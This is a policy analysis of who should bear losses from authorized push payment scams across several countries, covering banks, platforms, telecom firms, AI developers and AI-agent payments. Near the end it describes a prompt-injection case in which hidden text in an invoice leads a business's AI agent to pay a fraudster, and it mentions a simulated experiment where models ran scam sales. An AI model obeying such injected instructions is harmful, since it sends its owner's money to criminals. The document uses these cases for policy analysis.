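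The loss of India's mandatory delay is more serious than the same loss would be in Britain. British banks would still have a reason to delay suspicious payments, because they have to refund most deceived customers. Indian banks usually don't have to, so without a required delay they have much less reason to give deceived customers time to change their minds.

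## Making platforms and telecom companies share the loss

Scammers usually reach victims through a social network, a marketplace or a phone call, before a bank can delay the payment. The companies that run these channels rarely bear any of the loss. The EU, Australia and Singapore have each designed rules to make some of them pay, but the rules treat the same scam very differently.

### Where British scams begin

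In 2023, 69% of British APP scams started on online platforms and 12% started with calls or texts, according to Frontier Economics. Platform scams accounted for 30% of the money lost, and calls and texts for 31%. These figures come from the Payment Systems Regulator's *Unmasking how fraudsters target UK consumers in the digital age* (2024), which is based on data from the 14 largest banking groups on where victims thought each scam had started. The regulator's table puts the platforms' share of losses at 26%. Adding dating and holiday-rental sites brings it close to 30%, which may explain the difference.

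The table compares the regulator's figures for 2023 with later UK Finance figures, as reported in PYMNTS's *UK APP Fraud Jumps 19% as Scammers Abuse Online Platforms* and by Business Quarter.

| Period | Online, share of cases | Online, share of losses | Telecom, share of cases | Telecom, share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 69% | 26% | 12% | 31% |
| 2025 | 66% | 32% | 17% | 28% |
| First half of 2026 | 58% | 33% | 16% | 33% |

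The first row is not fully comparable with the others, because the regulator counts WhatsApp as social media and UK Finance counts it as telecom.

In the first half of 2026, the average loss was about £1,300 in a scam that began online and £4,700 in one that began with a call or text. Most online cases are purchase scams, and fake sellers on Facebook, excluding its Marketplace, took an average of £290 per case in 2023. Phone scams include most bank and police impersonation, in which the caller often tries to empty the account. These impersonation scams made up more than half of the £107 million lost through calls and texts in 2023.

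A government that wants fewer people to be scammed should therefore start with social networks and marketplaces. Telecom companies matter just as much if it wants to reduce the money lost, and preventing one phone scam saves as much as preventing three or four online ones. Only 2% of cases in 2023 started with email, but they accounted for 10% of losses, mostly through altered invoices, and the average loss was almost £8,900.

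These figures depend on what victims remember and what bank staff write down. The regulator warns that a victim may name the phone call in which they agreed to pay, even if the scammer first found them on a dating site or social network. This could especially distort the figures for investment scams. Meta's platforms (Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp) were linked to 41% of those cases in 2023 but only 14% of the losses, while calls and texts were linked to 14% of cases and 23% of losses. Perhaps the victims who lost most had spent weeks on the phone with a fake adviser and no longer thought of the advertisement as the start of the scam. If so, the data understate the platforms' share of losses. The banks recorded no origin for another 26% of investment losses.

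### One fake advertisement under three laws

Suppose the criminals behind Crestvale Capital, the fake fund from the payee name check example, advertise it on a large social network. A woman fills in a form, an "adviser" calls her, and she sends 15,000 in her local currency to the fund's account. In Britain, she would normally get £14,900 back, after a £100 excess. Her bank and Crestvale's bank would split the cost, and the social network and the phone company would pay nothing.

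| Place | Who pays her | What she or her bank must prove |
|---|---|---|
| EU (not yet law) | Usually nobody, but her bank if it lacked proper fraud controls | The bank's failure. To recover from the platform, the bank must show that the platform knew about the advertisement and left it up |
| Australia | Any regulated company that breached its duties | The breach, and that it caused her loss |
| Singapore | Nobody | Nothing she could prove would help, because she authorized the payment |

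**The EU's payment services regulation** would give customers an automatic refund in only one type of APP scam. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), a payment firm must refund the full amount if a scammer poses as one of its employees and the customer reports the fraud to both the firm and the police. The victim of the Crestvale scam would have no such right, because Crestvale pretends to be a fund, not her bank. She would have to rely on a more general rule, described in the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, that makes a payment firm liable if it fails to put appropriate fraud prevention in place.

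The platform owes her nothing directly. Linklaters explains that if her bank has refunded her, it can seek the money from the platform only if someone told the platform about the fraudulent content and the platform failed to remove it. Freshfields describes this as a right of recourse against hosting companies that store illegal content which gives rise to the payment. The bank would therefore also have to connect her payment to the Crestvale advertisement, not just to the phone call that followed.

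In most investment scams, the bank would have nothing to recover from the platform because it would not owe the victim a refund. The platform's liability would matter more if the advertisement had offered a savings bond from her own bank and the caller had claimed to work there. The bank would then have to refund her, and would have a reason to find out how long the platform had known about the fraud.

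Liability that begins with a report also fails to cover the earliest victims. If the advertisement runs for a week and the first report arrives on Thursday, the platform owes nothing to people who were misled from Monday to Wednesday. Criminals can use AI to produce a hundred versions under different names, and each may need its own report. To fill part of this gap, the regulation places separate duties on very large platforms and search engines, under European Commission supervision. Financial advertisers will have to show these platforms that they are authorized to offer their services. A platform that enforced this properly would reject the Crestvale advertisement before anyone saw it.

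None of this is law yet. The EU's Parliament and Council, which represents national governments, reached a deal on 27 November 2025. The Council adopted the text by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026), but Parliament still has to hold its second reading. Changes look unlikely because Parliament's economic committee approved the deal by 50 votes to 2, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026), and the committee's chair has said she would recommend accepting the Council's text unamended.

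**Australia's Scams Prevention Framework**, which parliament passed in February 2025, requires companies in several industries to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams, and to have a way to handle complaints. These duties apply to an industry only once the government designates it. The government's first candidates were banks, telecom companies and three kinds of online service: social media, paid search advertising and direct messaging.

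The framework covers payments that victims authorize, so the Crestvale victim could complain to her bank, the social network and the phone company. If they rejected her complaint, she could take it to an ombudsman scheme or sue. She would have to show that a company failed to take reasonable steps and that the failure caused her loss, so she would get nothing if every company had acted reasonably. If the network had left the advertisement up after 20 complaints and the bank had ignored a warning about Crestvale's account, a court could divide the A$15,000 loss between them according to their responsibility. The network might pay A$9,000 and the bank A$6,000.

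Unlike the EU's right of recourse, the Australian design does not depend on a bank paying first. But as with any negligence rule, the victim would struggle to get proof, because she does not know how many people complained about the advertisement or how the network's software classified it. Regulators can demand those records and seek penalties of more than A$50 million for serious breaches. For large companies, the threat of those penalties is probably a stronger incentive than individual claims.

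Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since 16 December 2024, assigns losses in sequence, starting with the bank. The bank bears the whole loss if it failed in any of its listed duties, such as sending alerts about outgoing payments or imposing a cooling-off period on a new device. If the bank met its duties but the telecom company failed in its own, the telecom company bears the whole loss. The telecom company's duties concern text messages and include blocking those that contain known phishing links. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss.

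However, the framework covers only phishing in which the victim enters their login details on a fake website and the criminal then makes the payment. It excludes payments that victims authorize, including those in investment and romance scams, so the Crestvale victim has no claim. The sequence also leaves out social networks, so if the advertisement had led her to a fake bank login page, her bank might have to pay, but the network that sold the advertisement would not.

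The sequence gives banks a stronger incentive than a fixed split would, because a single missed alert could cost a bank the whole S$15,000 loss instead of half. The telecom company's incentive is weaker, because it pays nothing whenever the bank has also failed.

### The argument for charging platforms

Before any bank sees a payment, a social network has data on who bought an advertisement, where it links and how many users have complained. By removing the advertisement, it can protect everyone who would have seen it, while banks have to stop the victims' payments one at a time. Marketplaces have similar control over purchase scams, which made up 69% of British APP cases in the first half of 2026. UK Finance wants them to verify sellers and provide secure payment, so that buyers have less reason to send a bank transfer to a stranger.

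Platforms also earn money from fraudulent advertisements. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta had internally projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and overly inclusive. Even a much smaller share would weaken a platform's incentive to screen advertisements. If Crestvale pays a network £200 for advertising and a review costs £20, reviewing and rejecting the advertisement leaves the network £220 worse off than running it unchecked. The victims' losses don't affect this calculation unless a law makes the network liable for them.

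Reputation gives platforms some reason to act against scams. In a survey for the Payment Systems Regulator, 41% of victims reported trusting social media less after the scam, while about a tenth had lost confidence in banks. 22% were satisfied with how the platform responded, compared with 74% for their bank. But people who distrust a social network may keep using it because their friends do, and the advertisers who fund it are not the victims of the scams.

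Banks have a financial interest in this argument, since they save whatever platforms pay. The consumer group Which? has no such interest, but it also blames companies like Meta for letting fraudsters operate unchecked while consumers pay. Some of the people Frontier Economics interviewed thought the refund requirement could not be fully effective while it excluded platforms and telecom companies.

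The platform liability clause was a modest gain for Parliament. According to Freshfields, negotiators discussed specific liability rules for large technical service companies but left them out, apart from the right of recourse against hosts. René Repasi, one of Parliament's negotiators, called the clause a "win for Parliament" in Agence Europe's *Payment services*.

### Objections to platform liability

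Many losses cannot be traced to one contact. In Which?'s *Scammers are thriving on Meta's social media platforms*, the fraud expert Chiara Cavaglieri describes a victim who clicks on a fake advertisement, visits a malicious website, exchanges texts with the scammer, takes a call from a fake bank and sends money to a crypto app. Any of the companies involved might have stopped the scam, and each can say another was the real cause. In one of the regulator's case studies, a victim lost more than £2,000 in a crypto scheme after seeing a friend's post about it, and later learned that someone had hacked the friend's account. A bank could record that scam under either social media or "family/friend".

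Lawmakers can avoid having to trace each loss by charging platforms according to their share of all reported scams. UK Finance has suggested that technology and telecom companies could have to contribute to the cost of fraud prevention. A contribution based on company size would raise money but give companies no reason to remove scams. One based on reported scams would reward prevention, but banks would gain from recording Facebook as the source whenever the origin was doubtful, so platforms would need access to the evidence and a way to dispute it. The charges would also depend on how scams are categorized. If Britain charged each industry using UK Finance's categories, telecom companies could end up paying for scams on WhatsApp, which Meta owns.

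Digital rights groups have long argued that making hosts liable for what users post leads them to remove too much, and the same could happen with advertisements. Suppose a platform earns €5 from a small advertisement that has a 1% chance of causing a €1,500 loss. Covering the loss would cost the platform €15 on average, so it would reject the advertisement and others like it. For every 100 advertisements it rejected, it would prevent an average of €1,500 in fraud. But if each honest advertisement was worth €30 to its advertiser, the 99 honest advertisers would lose €2,970 in total. New and small companies would suffer most, because they have no track record to distinguish them from Crestvale.

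The EU design limits this problem by making platforms pay only after they ignore a report, so they can keep running advertisements that nobody has complained about. But the safest policy would then be to delete everything that anyone reports, and a dishonest company could use false reports to get a competitor's advertisements removed. Australia's framework protects companies from being sued when they block something in good faith for up to 28 days while they investigate. This encourages quick action against scams, but when a platform blocks an honest advertiser by mistake, the advertiser bears the loss.

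In its June 2025 criticism of the EU regulation, the technology industry association CCIA Europe argued that an unconditional refund right for payments initiated by merchants would force merchants to accept abusive claims. It also argued that companies supplying payment infrastructure faced excessive liability. Neither argument concerns social networks, but false claims could also become a problem for them if a victim only had to name the platform to get a refund.

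Platform liability could also weaken banks' incentives by dividing the loss further. If platforms covered a third of every British refund, the sending and receiving firms would each bear a third instead of half. Receiving firms probably started looking for mule accounts because they had to pay half, so the change would weaken the part of Britain's rule that seems to have worked best. Platforms cannot make up for weaker checks by receiving firms because they do not see the accounts.

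The EU and Australian designs mostly avoid that trade-off because neither assigns platforms a fixed share of the loss. A European bank deciding whether to check a payment does not know whether a platform has ignored a report, so it cannot count on recovering the money. In Australia, a bank is liable for its own failures whatever the platform did, and penalties come on top of compensation. The companies at fault can therefore pay more in total than the victim lost, the kind of remedy Holmstrom proposed for shared losses.

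Platforms have so far been more willing to exchange information about scams than to contribute money. Meta's Fraud Intelligence Reciprocal Exchange lets British banks send Meta details of scams, and Meta has extended it to more banks after a successful pilot, according to Vixio's *UK Payment Regulator's APP Fraud Investigation*. If platforms become liable when they don't act soon enough on a bank's report, they have a reason to act quickly, but also a reason not to join a voluntary scheme that brings in more reports. A law that relies on reports therefore needs to require platforms to accept them.

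### Calls and texts

Telecom companies have less control over a scam than platforms do. Anyone can inspect an advertisement while it is up, but a call is private and may end before anyone complains. Few customers would want their phone company to listen in. The company can, however, check whether a call really comes from the number it displays, whether a text comes from the bank named as its sender, and whether one new number is calling thousands of people.

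These duties are specific and leave records, so a negligence rule should suit telecom companies better than strict liability. Singapore's rule for texts is a good example, and extending it to calls that show false numbers would cover more of the losses. The EU regulation will also put duties on electronic communications companies, but the right of recourse that Freshfields describes applies to hosting companies. That right does little about scams that begin with calls and texts, which cost British victims as much as scams that begin online.

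A duty to block false numbers would not stop every impersonation scam, because a scammer can call from a genuine number and claim to be from the bank. The phone company would then have met its duties, and it is hard to say what more it should have done.

### Developers of AI tools

None of the three laws assigns scam losses to AI developers. PwC Legal lists the kinds of company that the EU's payment regulation will affect for the first time, including telecom companies, hosting companies, phone manufacturers and very large platforms. AI developers are not on the list, though one that also runs a very large search engine would be covered in that role. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software and AI systems as products, but it compensates people for injuries, damaged property and destroyed data, so it would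 not help a victim who lost only money. No court appears to have ordered an AI developer to repay the victim of a payment scam.

How much a developer could be expected to prevent depends on what it can see when someone uses its tool. Crestvale might use one service to build its website, another to write messages and a third to generate the adviser's voice. In FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms*, Ruth Ray of UK Finance says AI lets criminals set up websites quickly and make a fake business look legitimate. The company that supplied the website tool sees a request for a page about an investment fund, which thousands of honest firms also want, but it doesn't see the victim or the payment.

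A voice-cloning company can see a little more because it has the recording and the script. It can also ask for proof that the speaker agreed to the cloning. Requiring this proof would make it harder to impersonate someone's son, but Crestvale's adviser does not need to sound like a specific person.

A chatbot company can see entire conversations if the scammer runs them through its service. Models can sometimes recognize the scam, as Squire's simulated furniture sales showed. But if a worker pastes in one friendly message at a time for translation, the model has very little evidence of fraud. The provider of an AI agent is in the best position to detect a scam. If one customer's agent registers a web address, buys advertisements, writes to 500 people and gives them all the same account number, the provider has records of most of the scam.

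Strict liability would therefore be unsuitable for these companies, because most of them could not tell Crestvale from a real customer. A duty like the one the EU plans for hosts would be more reasonable. If a bank or the police reported that an account was being used for fraud and the developer failed to close it, the developer could owe a share of later losses. The US Federal Trade Commission made a similar proposal in 2024, to extend its rule against impersonation to companies that supply tools they know, or have reason to know, will be used for impersonation.

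Such a duty cannot cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer keeps no records of how people use them and has no accounts to close. It may earn nothing from the scammer and may be in a country where the victim cannot sue. A law could hold the developer liable for releasing the model at all, but millions of honest users also use the same model to translate letters and write software, and copies already downloaded would keep working.

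Liability for hosted services would give scammers another reason to switch to open models. In Squire's experiment, a model from DeepSeek, which releases its models' weights, collected a payment in most of its conversations. Scammers who stayed with hosted services would not be much worse off either. If liability made their conversations ten times as expensive, each would cost about 15 cents, and a $70 furniture scam would need only about one buyer in 470 to pay to break even.

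## How the rules could change as AI persuasion improves

A liability rule prevents scams only if the party bearing the loss can still reduce the risk. AI can give firms more reason to check payments by making scams more common, but it can also weaken that incentive by making the checks less effective. A reform that works well under one of these changes may work badly under the other.

### When liability stops preventing scams

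In the earlier example, a firm could pay £6 to check a £1,000 payment that had a 2% risk of being a scam. The check halved the risk, but a firm bearing half the loss would not pay for it. The table shows what happens if AI doubles the risk and changes how well the check works.

| Risk without the check | Share of scams the check stops | Expected loss prevented | Saving to a firm bearing half | Who buys the check? |
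|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Half | £10 | £5 | Only a firm bearing the whole loss |
| 4% | Half | £20 | £10 | Either firm |
| 4% | A quarter | £10 | £5 | Only a firm bearing the whole loss |
| 4% | A tenth | £4 | £2 | Neither |

If scams become more common and the check works as well as before, bearing half the loss is enough of an incentive to carry it out. If AI doubles the risk and also halves the check's effect, the incentive is the same as it was originally, but the loss remaining after the check rises from £10 to £30.

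If the check stops only a tenth of scams, it prevents £4 of loss but costs £6, so the firm would not buy it even if it were liable for the whole loss. Charging the firm twice the loss would lead it to buy the check, but would waste £2. Liability still insures the victim, but it helps prevent scams only where some party can still reduce the risk.

A cheaper check would restore the incentive. If software could do the same job for £1, even a firm bearing half the loss would save £2 by buying it. Banks can use AI too, and a bank that expects to pay refunds has a reason to look for such savings.

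AI persuasion should make warnings and phone calls less effective, because a scammer's AI can supply a plausible answer to any question the bank asks. It should weaken mule detection much less. Detection also flags fewer genuine payments per scam caught as scams become more common. In the earlier example of a million payments, a detector flagged 125 genuine payments for every scam it caught. If the number of scams doubled and the detector's accuracy stayed the same, it would flag about 62.

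### Refusing refunds to careless customers

As scams become more convincing, they will deceive more people who were being careful. Regulators could respond by narrowing the grounds on which firms can refuse refunds. The Payment Systems Regulator is considering guidance on Britain's standard of caution. The guidance could, for instance, tell firms to refuse a refund only if a careful person would have seen through that particular scam.

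Refunding claims that are now rejected for lack of care should make little difference to how careful customers are, because the threat of losing a refund does not influence someone who sees no risk. It would also cost little. In the rule's first 18 months, firms refunded £316 million, or 88% of losses by the regulator's measure, and rejected 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care (PSR, 2026). If the rejected claims were about as large as the others, paying all of them would have cost roughly £7 million a year. Most of that would fall on the few firms that reject many claims.

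Payment firms that opposed mandatory refunds because of moral hazard would probably object to this too. They would have a stronger case if they argued that it would encourage false claims. AI can write three months of messages between a claimant and a made-up romance scammer, so a convincing chat history will no longer be good evidence that a scam took place. Firms would have to rely more on the receiving account's records.

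The duties to report promptly and answer questions are worth keeping. A victim can do both however persuasive the scammer was, and an early report improves the chance of freezing the money. Narrowing the standard would do little to shift fraud to other types of payment, because it changes who bears the loss while criminals can still use the same payments.

### Moving more of the loss to receiving firms

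If AI mainly weakens checks at the sending firm, the receiving firm should perhaps pay more than half of the reimbursement. In its evaluation, Frontier Economics found that incentives changed most clearly at receiving firms, but it made no policy recommendations.

Suppose the £1,000 payment carries a 4% risk of fraud, and screening the mule's account would halve that risk, cutting the expected loss from £40 to £20. A receiving firm that bears half the loss would pay up to £10 for the screening, and one that bears three-quarters would pay up to £15. But if the receiving firm bears three-quarters, the sending firm bears only a quarter. If a phone call could halve the remaining risk, the sending firm would pay up to £2.50 for it, instead of £5 under an equal split.

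Moving away from an equal split of liability would add some expensive account checks but lose some cheap payment checks, such as the phone call. Little is lost if AI has already made the call nearly useless, but if it still works, the equal split may be better. Nobody appears to have measured how quickly AI is weakening each kind of check, so a regulator would be guessing.

Increasing the receiving firm's share would also be hard on small firms. At the £85,000 cap, the receiving firm's cost for one claim would rise from £42,500 to £63,750. Criminals would also have more reason to use foreign accounts, whose banks pay nothing. A more selective rule would raise the receiving firm's share only when it had ignored a warning about the account. The rule could also charge firms that the money later passed through, which now pay nothing, if they had ignored a warning. Firms might then avoid looking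 for warnings, so the rule would have to include warnings they should have received.

### Refunds combined with minimum controls

A regulator can order firms to buy the £6 check instead of relying on their share of the loss to motivate them. This solves the problem of shared losses, because a firm has to run the check even if others get most of the benefit. Business Standard favors a similar combination for India, in which banks improve their fraud detection and compensate customers when the banks' own failures contribute to a loss.

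A required check could stay in force after it stops being worth its cost. If AI cuts its effect to a tenth, every firm would have to spend £6 to prevent £4 of loss. Britain has had a milder version of this problem with its detailed standards for confirming a customer's identity. An official review found that they had reduced fraud but made payments burdensome, according to the UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026). The government plans to let the FCA replace the standards with rules based on results.

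The regulator could hire testers to run AI-written scams against each bank every year, and stop requiring scam controls that no longer work. Keeping the refund duty alongside the required controls would give firms a reason to improve on them. The government is asking whether senior managers at payment and e-money firms should have more personal responsibility for financial crime. That might help at firms that treat fines as a cost of business, but it could also make managers too quick to close accounts.

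Minimum controls displace fraud only if they leave out some firms or payment types. India's draft controls exempt several kinds of small bank, so criminals will presumably shift to those banks.

### Crypto, foreign and same-bank payments

Britain's refund rule doesn't cover transfers between accounts at the same bank. This would be the easiest to close of the gaps that the consumer group Which? has pointed out. The bank would bear the whole loss, and the government could give the regulator the power to cover these transfers, which it now lacks, when payment law is rewritten.

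If the refund rules covered payments abroad, the British bank could not normally collect half the refund from the foreign bank, so it would bear the whole loss. That would encourage checks that firms now skip. Consumers lost £60 million to scams involving payments abroad in 2025, so the added refunds could not have exceeded that amount. Delayed remittances might be a bigger problem, because people who regularly send money to relatives abroad would face more questions.

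Crypto is harder because only the exchange sees where the cryptocurrency goes. A rule could treat the exchange as the receiving firm and make it pay half. But a customer could send cryptocurrency to their own private wallet and claim that a scammer controlled it, which neither the bank nor the exchange could easily disprove. A lower cap on crypto claims, or a hold on first withdrawals to a new wallet, would limit the losses.

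Even a rule that covered exchanges could leave a gap. Stablecoins are crypto tokens that aim to hold a steady value against a currency. The UK government intends to regulate payments in them only if the issuer is in the UK or a country whose rules the UK recognizes. If a refund duty covered only those stablecoins, scammers would ask for others.

### Delays that a coached victim cannot waive

When the Reserve Bank of India proposed its one-hour delay, it warned that fraudsters might persuade victims to bypass the delay. Suppose a delay would stop half of all scams if no one waived it, but scammers can talk four out of five victims into waiving it. The delay would then stop only a tenth of scams, and on the £1,000 payment with a 4% risk, it would prevent £4 of expected loss instead of £20.

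A delay that nobody could waive would prevent the full £20 expected loss, so it would be worthwhile if waiting cost the customer less than that. At the average risk, it would prevent an expected loss of only about 5 pence, so a mandatory delay should apply only to large first payments to a payee.

Customers still need a way to make payments in real emergencies. They could pay a hospital deposit through a channel the scammer can't control, such as a visit to a bank branch, although this would be hard on people who live far from one.

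AI also changes how long a delay should be. A human scammer who stays on the line for an hour can't call other victims in that time, but an AI system can. During a short delay, banks should therefore rely less on the customer having second thoughts and more on investigating the receiving account. Scammers would respond by moving to payments without a delay, so the rule would have to cover every fast way of sending a large sum.

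### Pooled insurance and levies

A levy could collect the contributions that UK Finance wants from technology and telecom companies. In its response to the evaluation, the trade association complained that only banks refund victims and that this "is not stopping fraud". The fall in scams over Faster Payments suggests that refunds prevent some fraud, even though total APP losses have kept rising.

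How much a levy encourages companies to prevent scams depends on how the government calculates it. If each company paid into a common fund according to its size, and the fund paid the refunds, a bank with a tenth of the market would not spend £6 on a check that prevents £20 of loss, because the bank would save only £2. Pooling all refunds would therefore undo much of what Britain's rule has achieved. Charging companies according to the scams they let through would avoid this, if the companies could agree on where each scam began.

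A pool works better for losses that no firm now has to refund. In the rule's first year, eligible British claims exceeded the £85,000 cap by a total of £8.2 million. Refunding that excess from a pool would have cost about 0.16 pence per Faster Payment. Firms would lose little incentive to prevent fraud, since they already have no duty to pay these amounts, and a small firm could not fail because of one huge claim. A pool would not displace fraud much either, though a criminal might use the promise of a full refund to reassure a wealthy victim.

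### Whether refunds stay affordable

If AI keeps increasing fraud, full refunds could become too expensive for some firms, and banks could reject customers they think scammers will target. British firms returned £205.7 million to victims in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter. If that rate continued, the total for the year would be about 16% higher than in 2025.

Large banks could absorb a much bigger increase in scam losses than young payment companies could. A fivefold rise would raise the cost of refunding every Faster Payments scam from about 9 pence to less than 50 pence per payment. But a young company that spends 3% of its revenue on refunds and keeps 5% as profit would have no profit left if scam losses reached 2.7 times their present level.

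As AI improves scams, banks could gain by closing accounts that are profitable today. In the earlier example, a bank gained by closing an account that earned it £30 a year because it expected to pay £40 in refunds. If AI doubles the risk, a similar account with expected refunds of £20 today will also reach £40. The UK government now generally requires firms to give 90 days' notice and a clear explanation before closing an account. This gives customers time to find another bank but does not require any bank to accept them.

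Losses from APP scams do not disappear when firms stop refunding them. Britain is the only country that mandates refunds for these scams, according to Seers of Reuters, but people elsewhere lose money to them too. *Bank watchdog demands tougher action on scams*, from The Dublin Channel, reports that APP scams in Ireland cost €74.8 million and made up more than 45% of payment fraud by value, up from 35% in 2024. The Central Bank of Ireland wants firms to do more to avoid leaving victims out of pocket.

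This reply is right about the total cost. Scam losses of £1 billion would cost society just as much if victims bore them instead of banks, and victims are usually less able to bear them. Ending refunds would also remove a reason to prevent scams. But the reply does not solve the problem of exclusion, because a bank can avoid refunds more easily by turning customers away than by stopping scams. Caps, a pool for the largest losses and a right to a basic account would address exclusion more directly than abolishing refunds.

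### What would help in each country

The PSR plans to publish its next decision on the scope of Britain's rule in May 2027, with changes taking effect within the following six months. Of the roughly 438,300 claims customers reported in the rule's first 18 months, 301,500 were in scope and nearly a third were not. A wider scope would prevent scams only if many of the excluded claims were frauds that a British firm could have stopped, rather than disputes with genuine traders such as builders. The regulator has also discussed the 13-month deadline for claims with firms and consumer groups. Extending it would cover more victims of investment fraud, but it would improve prevention only if firms took account of refunds they might owe years later.

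Brazil would need to make firms bear some of the losses that freezing cannot recover. In the earlier example, a check on new customers cost R$20 per applicant and prevented R$50 of scam losses by catching half of the mules. A receiving bank would pay for the check if it bore at least 40% of the loss. If AI-generated faces reduced the share of mules caught to a quarter, the bank would have to bear at least 80%.

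A full guarantee in Brazil would have cost about 8 centavos per Pix payment in 2025, judging by the losses that firms could not return because accounts held too little money. That is affordable on average, but the guarantee would work only if banks decided claims consistently. Banks now have little reason to deny that a scam occurred, but a duty to refund victims would give them one. The central bank should therefore set its minimum criteria for fraud before it adds any such duty.

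Banks in India bear such a small share of the losses that even a large rise in fraud would hardly affect them. If AI doubled the fraud risk on a ₹20,000 payment to 4%, a check that halved that risk would prevent ₹400 of expected loss but save each bank only ₹40. If the two banks split the scheme's 85% compensation equally, each would save ₹170. A larger share would also reduce the incentive for the customer's bank to blame the customer. On a ₹20,000 loss, the bank now saves ₹18,000 by finding that the customer was negligent rather than the bank. If the banks split the compensation equally, it would save ₹11,500.

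Raising the share that banks pay will do little about most APP scams unless India also covers customers who were tricked without being threatened. The Supreme Court's order could achieve this if the central bank defines due diligence to include spotting unusual payments and likely mules.

Kenya has not decided who will bear scam losses, and it could gain the most from making the provider bear them. For a £1,000 payment with a 4% risk of fraud, the £6 check is worth buying if it stops more than 15% of scams when the firm bears the whole loss, or more than 30% when it bears half. Safaricom usually serves both the payer and the recipient, so under a full refund duty it would usually bear the whole loss. It would therefore still have a reason to use many checks that AI had made too weak to be worthwhile for a British bank bearing half. This would work only if the guidelines covered transfers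 within one provider and someone outside Safaricom could inspect its records. A low initial cap on refunds would limit the cost while regulators find out how much people lose.

### Payments by a customer's AI agent

All these rules assume that the scammer deceives a person. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, can now find a seller and pay for the goods itself. The volume is still small. The British department store John Lewis says AI agents account for 2.5% of searches, up from 0.3% a year ago, according to *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary by Arzu Abbasova for the British security think tank RUSI.

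Abbasova imagines a very small business whose AI agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to use new bank details (prompt injection), and the agent does so. British law lets people consent to payments in advance, so the bank can argue that the owner authorized this one. But the refund rule defines an APP scam as deceiving "a consumer", and here the fraudster deceived only software.

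Liability for an AI agent's payment depends on what the agent's owner consented to. Ashfords, a British law firm, argues in *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) that this consent should consist of specific limits, such as maximum amounts, approved payees and an expiry date. The table applies that idea to bank transfers under current British rules.

| What happens | Probable treatment |
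|---|---|
| A thief takes over the agent and pays himself | Unauthorized fraud |
| The agent exceeds the owner's spending limit | Unauthorized, if the limit was part of the owner's consent |
| The agent stays within its limits but obeys hidden text | Unclear |
| The agent recommends a fake shop and the owner approves the payment | APP scam |
| The agent pays a genuine invoice twice | A mistake, which neither fraud rule covers |

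After the shoe brand Russell & Bromley closed its website in 2026, fraudsters set up copies of it, and ChatGPT included some of them in its answers to shoppers.

If a £900 invoice contains hidden text, who bears the loss depends on how the payment is classified. If the payment is unauthorized, the owner's bank normally refunds all £900. If it is an APP scam and the bank deducts the full excess, the owner gets back £800 and each bank pays £400. If it is neither, the owner loses the full £900. No rule settles which classification applies, but there is a good argument for treating the payment as an APP scam, because a criminal who fools a company's bookkeeper with a false invoice has deceived the company, and an agent does the bookkeeper's job.

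The facts may also be hard to establish. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) explains that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorized. Ashfords wants providers to keep a record of the instruction, the limits in force, the information the agent relied on and any warning signs. Without that record, the customer would have to prove how the software reached its decision.

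AI agents could improve some checks, because they can compare the payee's name on every invoice and don't start ignoring warnings they see often. But the same trick may work on every copy of an agent. If hidden text deceived the agents of 10,000 businesses and each business lost £900, criminals could take £9 million before anyone noticed. The company that supplies the agent can correct the flaw in every copy at once, so it is often the cheapest cost avoider, but Britain's refund rule doesn't require it to pay anything.

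Ashfords argues that customers would not trust AI agents if they bore every loss from payments made within the limits they set, but that making providers pay for every unexpected result could make useful automation too expensive. A workable compromise would require the customer's bank to refund the loss first, then recover the money from the agent's supplier if the agent had exceeded its limits or a known attack had succeeded against it. Customers would bear losses caused by limits they had knowingly set too loosely. Banks would also have to send warnings to a person, because customers cannot consider a warning that only the agent has received.

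Regulators are still asking questions. In July 2026, the UK government asked whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorized payments need to change for AI agents. The FCA plans a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution (PYMNTS, 2026, *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*). In November, it told firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent and what liabilities this could create (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*). Technology companies whose agents make payments may also need FCA authorization.

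American Express introduced protection for purchases made by AI agents in April 2026, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. But Which? warns that having an agent between buyer and seller could give card companies grounds to deny an existing legal protection for credit card purchases. Bank transfers have no equivalent of either protection.

Banks could avoid the uncertainty by refusing all payments from agents. Some customers would then give the agent their password so it could log in as them. The bank would no longer know it was dealing with software, and it could blame the customer for sharing the password. If regulators want agents to identify themselves, they will have to make sure banks don't reject legitimate payments just because an agent made them.
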